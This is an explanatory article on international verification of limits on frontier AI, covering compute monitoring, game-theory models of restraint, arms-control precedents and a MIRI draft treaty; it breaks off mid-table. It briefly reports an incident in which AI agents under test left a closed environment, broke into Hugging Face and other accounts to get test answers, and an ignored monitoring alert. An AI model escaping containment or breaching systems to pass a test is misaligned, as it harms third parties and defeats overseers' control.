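# Trust between nations and international bodies to police AI

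## What is to be restrained, and who would watch

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone other than the builder checks whether companies and governments keep to agreed limits on the most powerful AI systems. As of December 2026, no worldwide body has that job. The demand for one comes from a lack of trust. A company or government that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival. Many therefore say they would accept restraint (slowing, limiting or giving up AI work they could do) if the others did the same, but that they cannot count on the others to do so. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, argue that states may refuse limits unless they can check on each other, which is called verification.

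How hard the checking would be depends a good deal on what is being checked, since some of what goes into AI is as visible as a power station and some is knowledge in an employee's head.

### What goes into frontier AI

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, making images or operating a computer. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. A frontier model can become ordinary within a year, and a rule that names a fixed level of ability will become outdated just as fast.

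The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are built. Developers first gather and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another) when it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with human ratings, or with automatic rewards for correct answers in subjects like mathematics. This stage needs less computing and more labour. Finally, engineers combine the model with other software. They may add filters that block harmful requests, or tools such as a web browser that turn the model into an agent, a system that pursues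 a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company can then sell the result, give it away, or keep it for its own staff.

According to the same experts, building a leading AI system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025. This pays for data, skilled people and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure compute by the number of chips or arithmetic operations.

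Would-be inspectors prefer to monitor compute because it is physical. Chips are made in factories, housed in buildings and use a lot of electricity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The largest buildings are easy enough to find. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of more than 60 giant data centres, in operation or under construction, with the capacity of about 12 million H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia model). That is roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed in the world, so inspecting all of these sites would still miss most of the chips. Many of the other chips may only be used to answer customers' questions, but developers need compute for both this and training, and a data centre looks the same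 from outside when its chips are switched from one to the other.

Algorithms and know-how are much harder to watch, and they can make up for missing chips. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model to copy much of its ability cheaply. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it spreads what the leaders have achieved. Developers have also learned to split training between several data centres. Both techniques weaken the link between a big building and a dangerous model, though that link is still fairly strong for the most advanced models.

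### Who builds it, and why 2026 brought alarm

The United States and China matter most. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what came on the market in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%. Its share of the number of chips is nearer 18%, but Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Epoch AI could work this out largely from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which would be useful for any future inspector to know.

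The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in chips would suggest. On December 3, 2026 the best model on public sale was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with the best open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He used a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

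| Model | Company | Score | Time since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 368 | leads |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 337 | 93 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 323 | 177 days |

Other companies are building models of similar ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Artificial Analysis scores from Kimi's launch in October, which put Moonshot's model slightly above the listed OpenAI and Google models and below only one of Anthropic's. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China among the competition. An agreement that covered the leaders would therefore need only two governments and perhaps ten companies. But all these rankings compare models the public can use. As Raschka points out, the laboratories may have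 reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside can say how far the best unreleased American model is ahead of the best unreleased Chinese one.

Calls for restraint grew much louder in the summer of 2026, partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Then, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an accident in which AI agents had left a closed test environment during an internal trial, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It later added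 that the agents had also got into a few accounts on other services. A week after the first disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

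### Misuse of finished models, and dangerous work on new ones

An oversight body for AI could look for misuse, where a person, group or state uses an AI system to do serious harm, or for reckless or secret development, where the danger comes from how a company or government builds the next model. People who want such a body do not always say which of the two it should look for.

The first risk is misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A gang could, for example, download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and use it to break into a hospital's network. The developer could not recall the model or see the gang's requests, and the gang could remove the model's built-in protections fairly easily. Inspectors of large data centres would see nothing either, because the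 gang needs only a few chips. The hospital's security staff would be in a position to notice, and after them the police, who would want a suspect and help from the country where the suspect lives. If the gang had instead rented a model through a company's own service, the company could have spotted the pattern and closed the account. In both cases, the evidence appears where people use the model.

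The company developing an AI system holds the evidence about its development, and there may be no criminal. In the July accident, for example, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately switched off some of the usual protections to find the upper limit. One model was already on sale, and the other was a more capable internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. By OpenAI's account, the models were fixated on solving the test and went into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers.

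A regulator who examined products before sale would never have seen the prototype. Police heard about the break-in because Hugging Face detected it, contained it and reported it to them. But according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI says that its security team also noticed the unusual activity. During those days, an investigator had a victim and a trail, but the explanation was in another company's test records. Whether the test was reckless is debatable, and to find out, somebody would have needed access to those records, preferably before the test began.

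This difference in where the evidence lies shapes the proposals. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. That limit is sensible for monitoring development, but it means the scheme would, by design, miss the gang with the downloaded model. The two problems overlap when a company decides to publish a model's weights, since that is a choice about development and the police have to deal with the results.

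### Four functions inside one word

"Oversight" also covers several distinct functions that different people can perform: setting the rules, monitoring what the parties do, judging whether the monitors' findings amount to a violation, and punishing the violator.

A compute threshold illustrates the difference between setting a rule and monitoring compliance with it. Suppose governments agree to ban any training run above a certain number of arithmetic operations unless the builder has a licence. Choosing the number is part of setting the rule, and even perfect monitoring cannot show that they chose well. Baker and colleagues say of their own work that proof a developer stayed under the limit does not establish whether the limit makes anyone safer.

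To monitor such a rule, inspectors would have to check that each party's declared uses of compute are what it claims. They would also have to look for undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They could never be as certain of the results of this search, because they would be looking for something that may not exist.

It also matters what a monitor is allowed to tell others. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.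 Someone who only counted chips would have missed it. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions mean a rival government would have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

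Judgement can fail even when monitoring works. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, more than three weeks before OpenAI's public disclosure, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Judgement is harder still between states, because a party may refuse to let inspectors in, and someone then has to decide what the refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear matters, others can presume that a refusal points to a violation.

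The same researchers are wary of tools that both check compliance and punish violations. A chip that can report on its own work might also let someone switch it off remotely, and whoever controlled that switch would have a great deal of power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

The comparison with police is therefore loose. A country's police investigate crimes and arrest people, with courts and prisons behind them. INTERPOL, which people tend to picture as the world's police, helps the forces of 196 member countries share data and work together. It makes no arrests and, as the legal charity Fair Trials explains, cannot investigate or prosecute crimes. An Interpol for AI might be useful against the gang in the hospital example, since it could pass leads from one country's police to another's, but it would have no inspectors to send into a data centre.

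The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does have inspectors, so it is the closer model for watching development. But it has no power to punish. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process set out in the agency's statute. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who reports it to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states. If the Board agrees, it informs all the members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. Governments therefore judge whether a state has complied, rather than the inspectors. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, in a resolution that the UK government (2025) published, and left questions of peace and security to the Security Council. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that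 the Board did not vote to send the case there until September 2026. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI, can each veto them.

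## Why distrust makes restraint hard to agree

The United States and China would have to agree on limits on AI before either could veto a penalty for breaking them. Distrust is the usual explanation for why such agreements are hard to reach. Political scientists have studied the problem for decades, mostly in the case of weapons, and can say fairly precisely when distrust will block a deal that both sides would like.

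### The security dilemma

A government that arms to protect itself also makes its neighbours less safe, whether it means to or not. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces it to the lack of an authority above states that could make and enforce rules. One of his examples is Britain, which needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders objected that it could only be an offensive weapon, but often overlooked that Germans saw the British fleet as a threat too.

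The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't know they are in it. A government that thinks its own arms are obviously defensive will take a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

Something similar may be happening with AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, Amodei fears, those projects could end up dominating democracies militarily. Bauschard answers that a very large American lead could push Chinese leaders to act, for example against Taiwan, before the advantage became permanent. Both could be right,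 because the same lead might make Americans feel safe enough to slow down and make China's leaders feel they have to hurry.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Jervis uses two games to show when cooperation is possible. In the stag hunt, which he takes from the philosopher Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at their post. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter's only reason to leave is therefore the fear that someone else will leave first.

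In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If they play only once, two rational players will both cheat.

Whether AI rivals face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what would happen to a developer that raced while the others held back. Someone who thinks a reckless developer would probably lose control of its own AI should see a stag hunt, because even the winner would have been better off if everyone had held back. Someone who expects the winner to survive and dominate the market or the battlefield should see a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the rivals may only need to convince each other that they mean to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need some way to catch cheating and respond to it, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has even more reason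 to cheat.

If both sides think an all-out race would be the worst outcome, they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side does best to back down if it is sure the other won't, so each tries to convince the other that it won't back down. A government that keeps warning that a race would end in catastrophe may be signalling to its rival that threats will work.

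People can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

### How much trust restraint needs

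A small example shows how trust and monitoring can stand in for each other. Suppose that two rivals each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain or to race. The payoffs to one side are as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

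Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself, which is a measure of trust. Let *d* be the chance that monitors catch a lone racer in time. If they do, both sides race and each gets a payoff of 2.

A side that restrains gets 4 if its rival does too, which happens with probability *p*. Otherwise the rival is racing, and the restrained side gets 2 if monitors catch the rival and 0 if they don't. On average, restraint is worth

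4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*).

Now suppose that it races, and write *T* for the payoff from racing alone. If the rival restrains, the racer gets 2 when monitors catch it and *T* when they don't. If the rival races as well, both get 2. On average, racing is worth

*p*[2*d* + (1 − *d*)*T*] + 2(1 − *p*).

Restraint pays when its average is the higher of the two. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (2 − 2*d*) / (6 − 4*d* − (1 − *d*)*T*).

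The right-hand side becomes (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − *d*) in the stag hunt (*T* = 3) and (2 − 2*d*)/(1 + *d*) in the prisoner's dilemma (*T* = 5).

| Chance of catching a lone racer in time (*d*) | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | unattainable |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Without monitoring, a side in the stag hunt should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach, so trust can't justify restraint unless monitors catch more than one in three of those who race alone. When monitors catch nine in ten, the two games are almost the same, and a government hardly needs to know which one its rival is playing. This is the best argument for verification, but it holds only if monitors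 catch the rival before it finishes.

Among other things, the example leaves out false alarms from monitors and additional players, both of which can make restraint harder to agree. If there is a one in ten chance that a false alarm will end an agreement both sides are keeping, the trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma at *d* = 0.5 rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If the chance is one in four, no amount of trust is enough. If a company has nine competitors, each 90% likely to restrain, there is only a 39% chance that all nine will, and one racer may be enough to undo the agreement.

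Repeated play makes cooperation easier. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma that goes on indefinitely works much like a stag hunt. Suppose a cheat gets 5 once, and then 2 in every later round because its partner has stopped cooperating. Steady cooperation is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. But the winner of an AI race may get so far ahead that nobody can retaliate later for its cheating. That would remove the future rounds and also make winning more attractive. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, even a side that completely trusted its rival would be tempted to race unless monitors caught about 89% of cheats.

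### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Rivals can also race gradually, each dropping a few precautions whenever a competitor does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

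In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that number is above 1.

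With µ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution, but five still face a 60% risk. The researchers therefore recommend building trust between nations and merging projects.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can increase the danger. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how capable both of them are, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. However, the teams in this model have no agreement to monitor, and they add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of reaching one. The ideal inspector would therefore confirm that a developer was keeping to the limit without revealing how good its models were. The paper's model also assumes that every team knows exactly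 how much danger each shortcut adds, which real companies don't.

### Trust through costly signals

A government can tell its rivals that it means well, but a government planning to cheat would say the same. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that trustworthy states can still identify themselves through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. It discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War in these terms.

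The size of the gesture matters. Both kinds of state lose if the other side exploits their goodwill, but only the untrustworthy one also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. In principle, then, there should be a gesture large enough that an untrustworthy state would refuse to make it but small enough that an honest one would agree. If a government opened one small, old data centre to foreign inspectors, nobody would learn much, because a government planning to race elsewhere could easily do the same. Opening every site at once would be convincing, but an honest government might not dare to do it.

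Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this idea in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The computer paired players at random and made each one either "benign", with stag hunt payoffs, or "hostile", with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the odds (one in three, one in two or two in three) that their partner was benign. Each pair played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the final round. In the final round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for cheating a partner who cooperated, $0.33 if both cheated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated.

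The signals worked in the direction Kydd's theory predicts. At the lowest opening stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a partner could learn little from a cooperative move. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85% of them, but fewer benign players dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

Even so, the students in Yoder and Haynes's experiment did much worse than the theory says they should. Averaged over all levels of trust, at best just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the final round. With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate whenever their partner is more likely than not to be benign, but even when that chance was two in three, the cooperation rate peaked at 54%. When initial trust was low, 60–80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might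 behave more rationally than students playing for a dollar. But their results suggest that people who would gain from cooperating can fail to do so quite often, even when the rules are clear and they don't have to worry about hidden data centres.

### Why governments resist inspection

Governments have signed few arms control agreements, which is odd if good monitoring can replace trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the reason is that monitoring can reveal too much. Inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating, but if they see too much, their side may do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected side can safely allow. In their model, if this conflict didn't exist, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

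In the worked example's prisoner's dilemma with *d* = 0.9, the trust needed was only 0.11. Now suppose that a cheat can also use the inspections to copy its rival's work. When monitors catch it and the race resumes, the cheat gets 3 and its victim gets 1, instead of 2 each. The trust needed rises to 0.58, and it would still be 0.5 if monitors caught every cheat.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Senior American officials mistakenly took this as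 evidence that it had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. They never agreed on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them at home. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

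The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

The risk of giving something away is greater with AI in at least one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, while a spy who learns how a missile works still has to build one. Some algorithms may also be simple enough to memorise. If the data centre also does military work, a visit could expose that too. Baker and colleagues therefore look for verification methods that keep models, data and code confidential. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would protect military secrets but not the weights.

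Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic. They compared 24 technologies on two points: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies rely on the technology. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else, and governments have let them in. Anti-satellite technology was both hard to tell apart from civilian technology and widely relied on. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone". They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess,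 though this would mean responding only after the damage is done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise finds that AI has no equivalent of the tools for verifying missile treaties.

This is a serious objection to a treaty on military AI, but a weaker one to a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. Coe and Vaynman similarly mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell civilian lorries from military ones. That ban would have harmed the civilian economy. A limit on AI training would give up whatever the larger models could have done for medicine, science and their owners' profits.

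A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying could in principle avoid the problem. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out, so some of the distrust would move to the inspectorate.

### Whether distrust is really the obstacle

Everything so far assumes that the rivals would like to restrain themselves if they could rely on each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects that assumption for arms control in general, and mocks the idea that opponents with hostile aims will limit the weapons they think they need to achieve them. Coe and Vaynman would answer that hostile aims don't matter if monitoring is good enough, because a would-be cheat expects an immediate response. In the worked example, this is true only if *d* is high and the response takes away what the cheat hoped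 to gain.

Disbelief in the danger is harder to deal with. A government that thinks AI is mostly safe may prefer a world where everyone races to one where everyone holds back. Better monitoring cannot help then, because that government has no agreement it wants to protect. There are some signs of this. Baker and colleagues describe Chinese officials retreating from stricter safety proposals amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and American lobbyists arguing that strict rules would hand the country's advantage to China. Financial incentives also discourage restraint. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes about AI, so a company could trust its competitors completely and still not want to slow down.

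Behaviour is better evidence of these motives than public statements, which are little use because a side that wants to win will also say that it is only afraid of losing. A government held back by distrust should become more willing to agree when someone offers inspections that protect its secrets. If it still refuses, ambition or disbelief in the danger becomes more likely, though Iraq shows how easily outsiders can overlook a secret that matters to the other side. A side with a comfortable lead should give up some of that lead to improve safety if fear is its main motive. A company that skips precautions which would barely slow it down probably doesn't believe in the danger.

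Leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's page on Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

The best evidence would be what leaders say in private. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Memoirs and Politburo records show that Soviet leaders came to think inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their country. American negotiators did not have these recordings, memoirs or records when they needed them.

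## The case for an international inspectorate

An international inspectorate is a body with the right to monitor sites and activities and report violations. The main argument for one is that inspectors don't need to know a government's motives. If they would catch cheating early enough, a government seeking an advantage has the same reason to keep to a limit as one acting out of fear.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States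 and China both paused but let everyone else carry on, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So no government can end the race by itself, and since the governments don't trust each other, "parties must have the means to verify compliance to their satisfaction".

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first claim depends heavily on the second. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, restraint made sense only once monitors caught more than one in three of those who raced alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*,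 also think that an agreement's political chances can depend on how well states can check it.

A treaty could leave the checking to American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which already watch each other's countries, but a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips in a building are doing. Spying would also be an awkward way to deal with third countries. The firms that make AI chips, their memory and the machines used to manufacture them are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They would probably show their records more readily to a body in which their own governments had a say than to a foreign intelligence service.

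### How the idea spread

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He modelled it on the IAEA, and wanted it to encourage peaceful uses of AI while helping states enforce a few global "red lines". The idea reached a wider public in 2023. In May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, able to inspect systems and require audits. In June, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour such an agency.

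OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026. He expected that the world might need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and wanted it to respond quickly to changing circumstances (Business Report, 2026). In the same speech, he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin" (NDTV).

In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that the United States lead the body and that China be a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane suggested starting with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and connecting it with the AI safety institutes other countries were creating. White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

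Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned that full recursive self-improvement could make AI harder to control. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would support a pause on condition that several leading, well-funded laboratories in more than one country accepted the same terms. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described this as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. That seems right, since someone would have to check companies in at least two rival countries.

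A few days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Their reason was that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

OpenAI's later statements are softer. In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) called enforcement the open question. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented American law as the groundwork for a US-led global framework. By September, Lehane was asking for "compatible international approaches"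 to several matters, including when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Governments could adopt such approaches without creating an agency.

These statements matter because they come from companies that inspectors would visit. But by Kydd's standard they are weak signals, because a company risks little by endorsing a body that its own government seems unlikely to accept. A US-led body that rewards compliance with access to American technology would also suit an American company.

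### Inside the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so their treaty is much stricter than anything OpenAI has proposed. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. This avoids some of the difficulty of telling military and civilian projects apart.

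The limits are compute thresholds:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, shows inspectors the code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written permission |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the limit of 10²⁴ training operations is still low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so its makers could not legally train it again. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because nobody can recall the many open-weight ones, but could not retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit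 what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

To apply these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and house it at a declared site, a facility the country has reported to the inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

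The number 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would need for a banned run. Under fairly favourable conditions, 16 H100 chips carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. One small hidden cluster is therefore not much use for a banned run. But fifty of them working together, with chips worth some $25 million, could reach 10²⁴ in about two weeks. The treaty counts linked clusters as one and forbids research into ways to train outside the monitored sites, but developers have already learned to split training between data centres.

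Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips and other countries normally could not, so access to hardware would be the main reward for joining. The treaty's council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

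The research ban is the hardest part to accept, but a limit on computation alone would quickly become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with only 10²² after a little over four years, or after about two and a half years if the factor were six. Sixteen chips could then train a banned model in about a week, without anyone needing permission.

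The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on ways to train AI outside the monitored sites, and on faster AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

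The plan would restrict research, which its proponents admit is normally a bad idea. This restriction would also be the hardest part of the plan to check, because ideas, unlike chip shipments, leave no customs record. Inspectors will learn less and less from counting researchers as AI does more of the work. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June 2026, so a handful of people with a legal model might now do work that once needed a large laboratory.

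### Who controls the inspectors

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a second version of the MIRI treaty, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version has the same training limits but gives control of the agency to different people. In the table, a "challenge inspection" is a short-notice inspection of a suspect site that another member requests.

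| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
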